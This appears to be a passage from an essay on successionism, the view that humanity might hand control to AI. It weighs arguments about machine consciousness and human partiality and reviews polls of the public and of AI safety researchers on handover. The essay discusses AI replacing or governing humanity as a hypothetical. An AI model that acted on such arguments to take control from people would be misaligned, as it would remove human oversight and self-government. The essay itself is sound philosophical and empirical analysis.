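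The comparison with children leaves out the people alive now. Parents expect their children to outlive them, but not to kill them or take their home while they still live there. A successionist can avoid this objection by imagining a peaceful ending that wrongs nobody in any obvious way. Everyone alive is well cared for, people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children, and after a few centuries only machines are left.

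Whether handing control to AI would be good depends partly on whether the machines would be conscious, and philosophers have no agreed way to find that out. If the machines weren't conscious, they might fill the galaxy with factories and symphonies that nobody ever enjoyed. They might also care about things that neither we nor the strangest descendants Robin Hanson imagines would recognise as worthwhile. Yudkowsky described this danger in *Value is Fragile*.

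But if the machines were conscious, happy and kind, successionists could accuse anyone who still preferred humans of a prejudice like racism. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected that comparison. He thought human beings may take their own side without first proving that they are the most valuable inhabitants of the universe, just as a woman may rescue her son first without proving that he is the best boy in the class. Cohen's defence of a bias in favour of existing valuable things supports the same conclusion, because something can be worth keeping even when a better replacement is available. Neither argument permits people to mistreat conscious machines, and people could welcome them as neighbours while declining to be replaced by them.

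### What the public and AI researchers think

Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the public, and a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults gives that claim some support. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. But the question was about building such AI, and someone who wants to wait for proof of safety could still be happy for a proven AI to govern.

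The polls in news coverage of the November dispute are less relevant still. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Many of those opponents may have been thinking about noise and electricity bills.

In 2021 IE University in Spain published the survey that came closest to asking whether people would hand control to AI. It asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. Fifty-one percent of the Europeans were in favour, rising to 66 percent in Spain. In China 75 percent approved, but 69 percent in Britain and 60 percent in the United States were against. Many of the Europeans may only have been expressing contempt for their politicians. They also answered before ChatGPT existed, when hardly anyone had used an AI that could argue with them.

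No comparable survey shows how many AI researchers favour handover. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the large companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside those companies. Teslo formed this impression from conversations, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. The group she describes ranges from people who would welcome a benevolent AI ruler to people who are resigned to one. Williams repeats the figure as the share who support handover, but that would include a resigned developer who told Teslo that handover was not the outcome he preferred.
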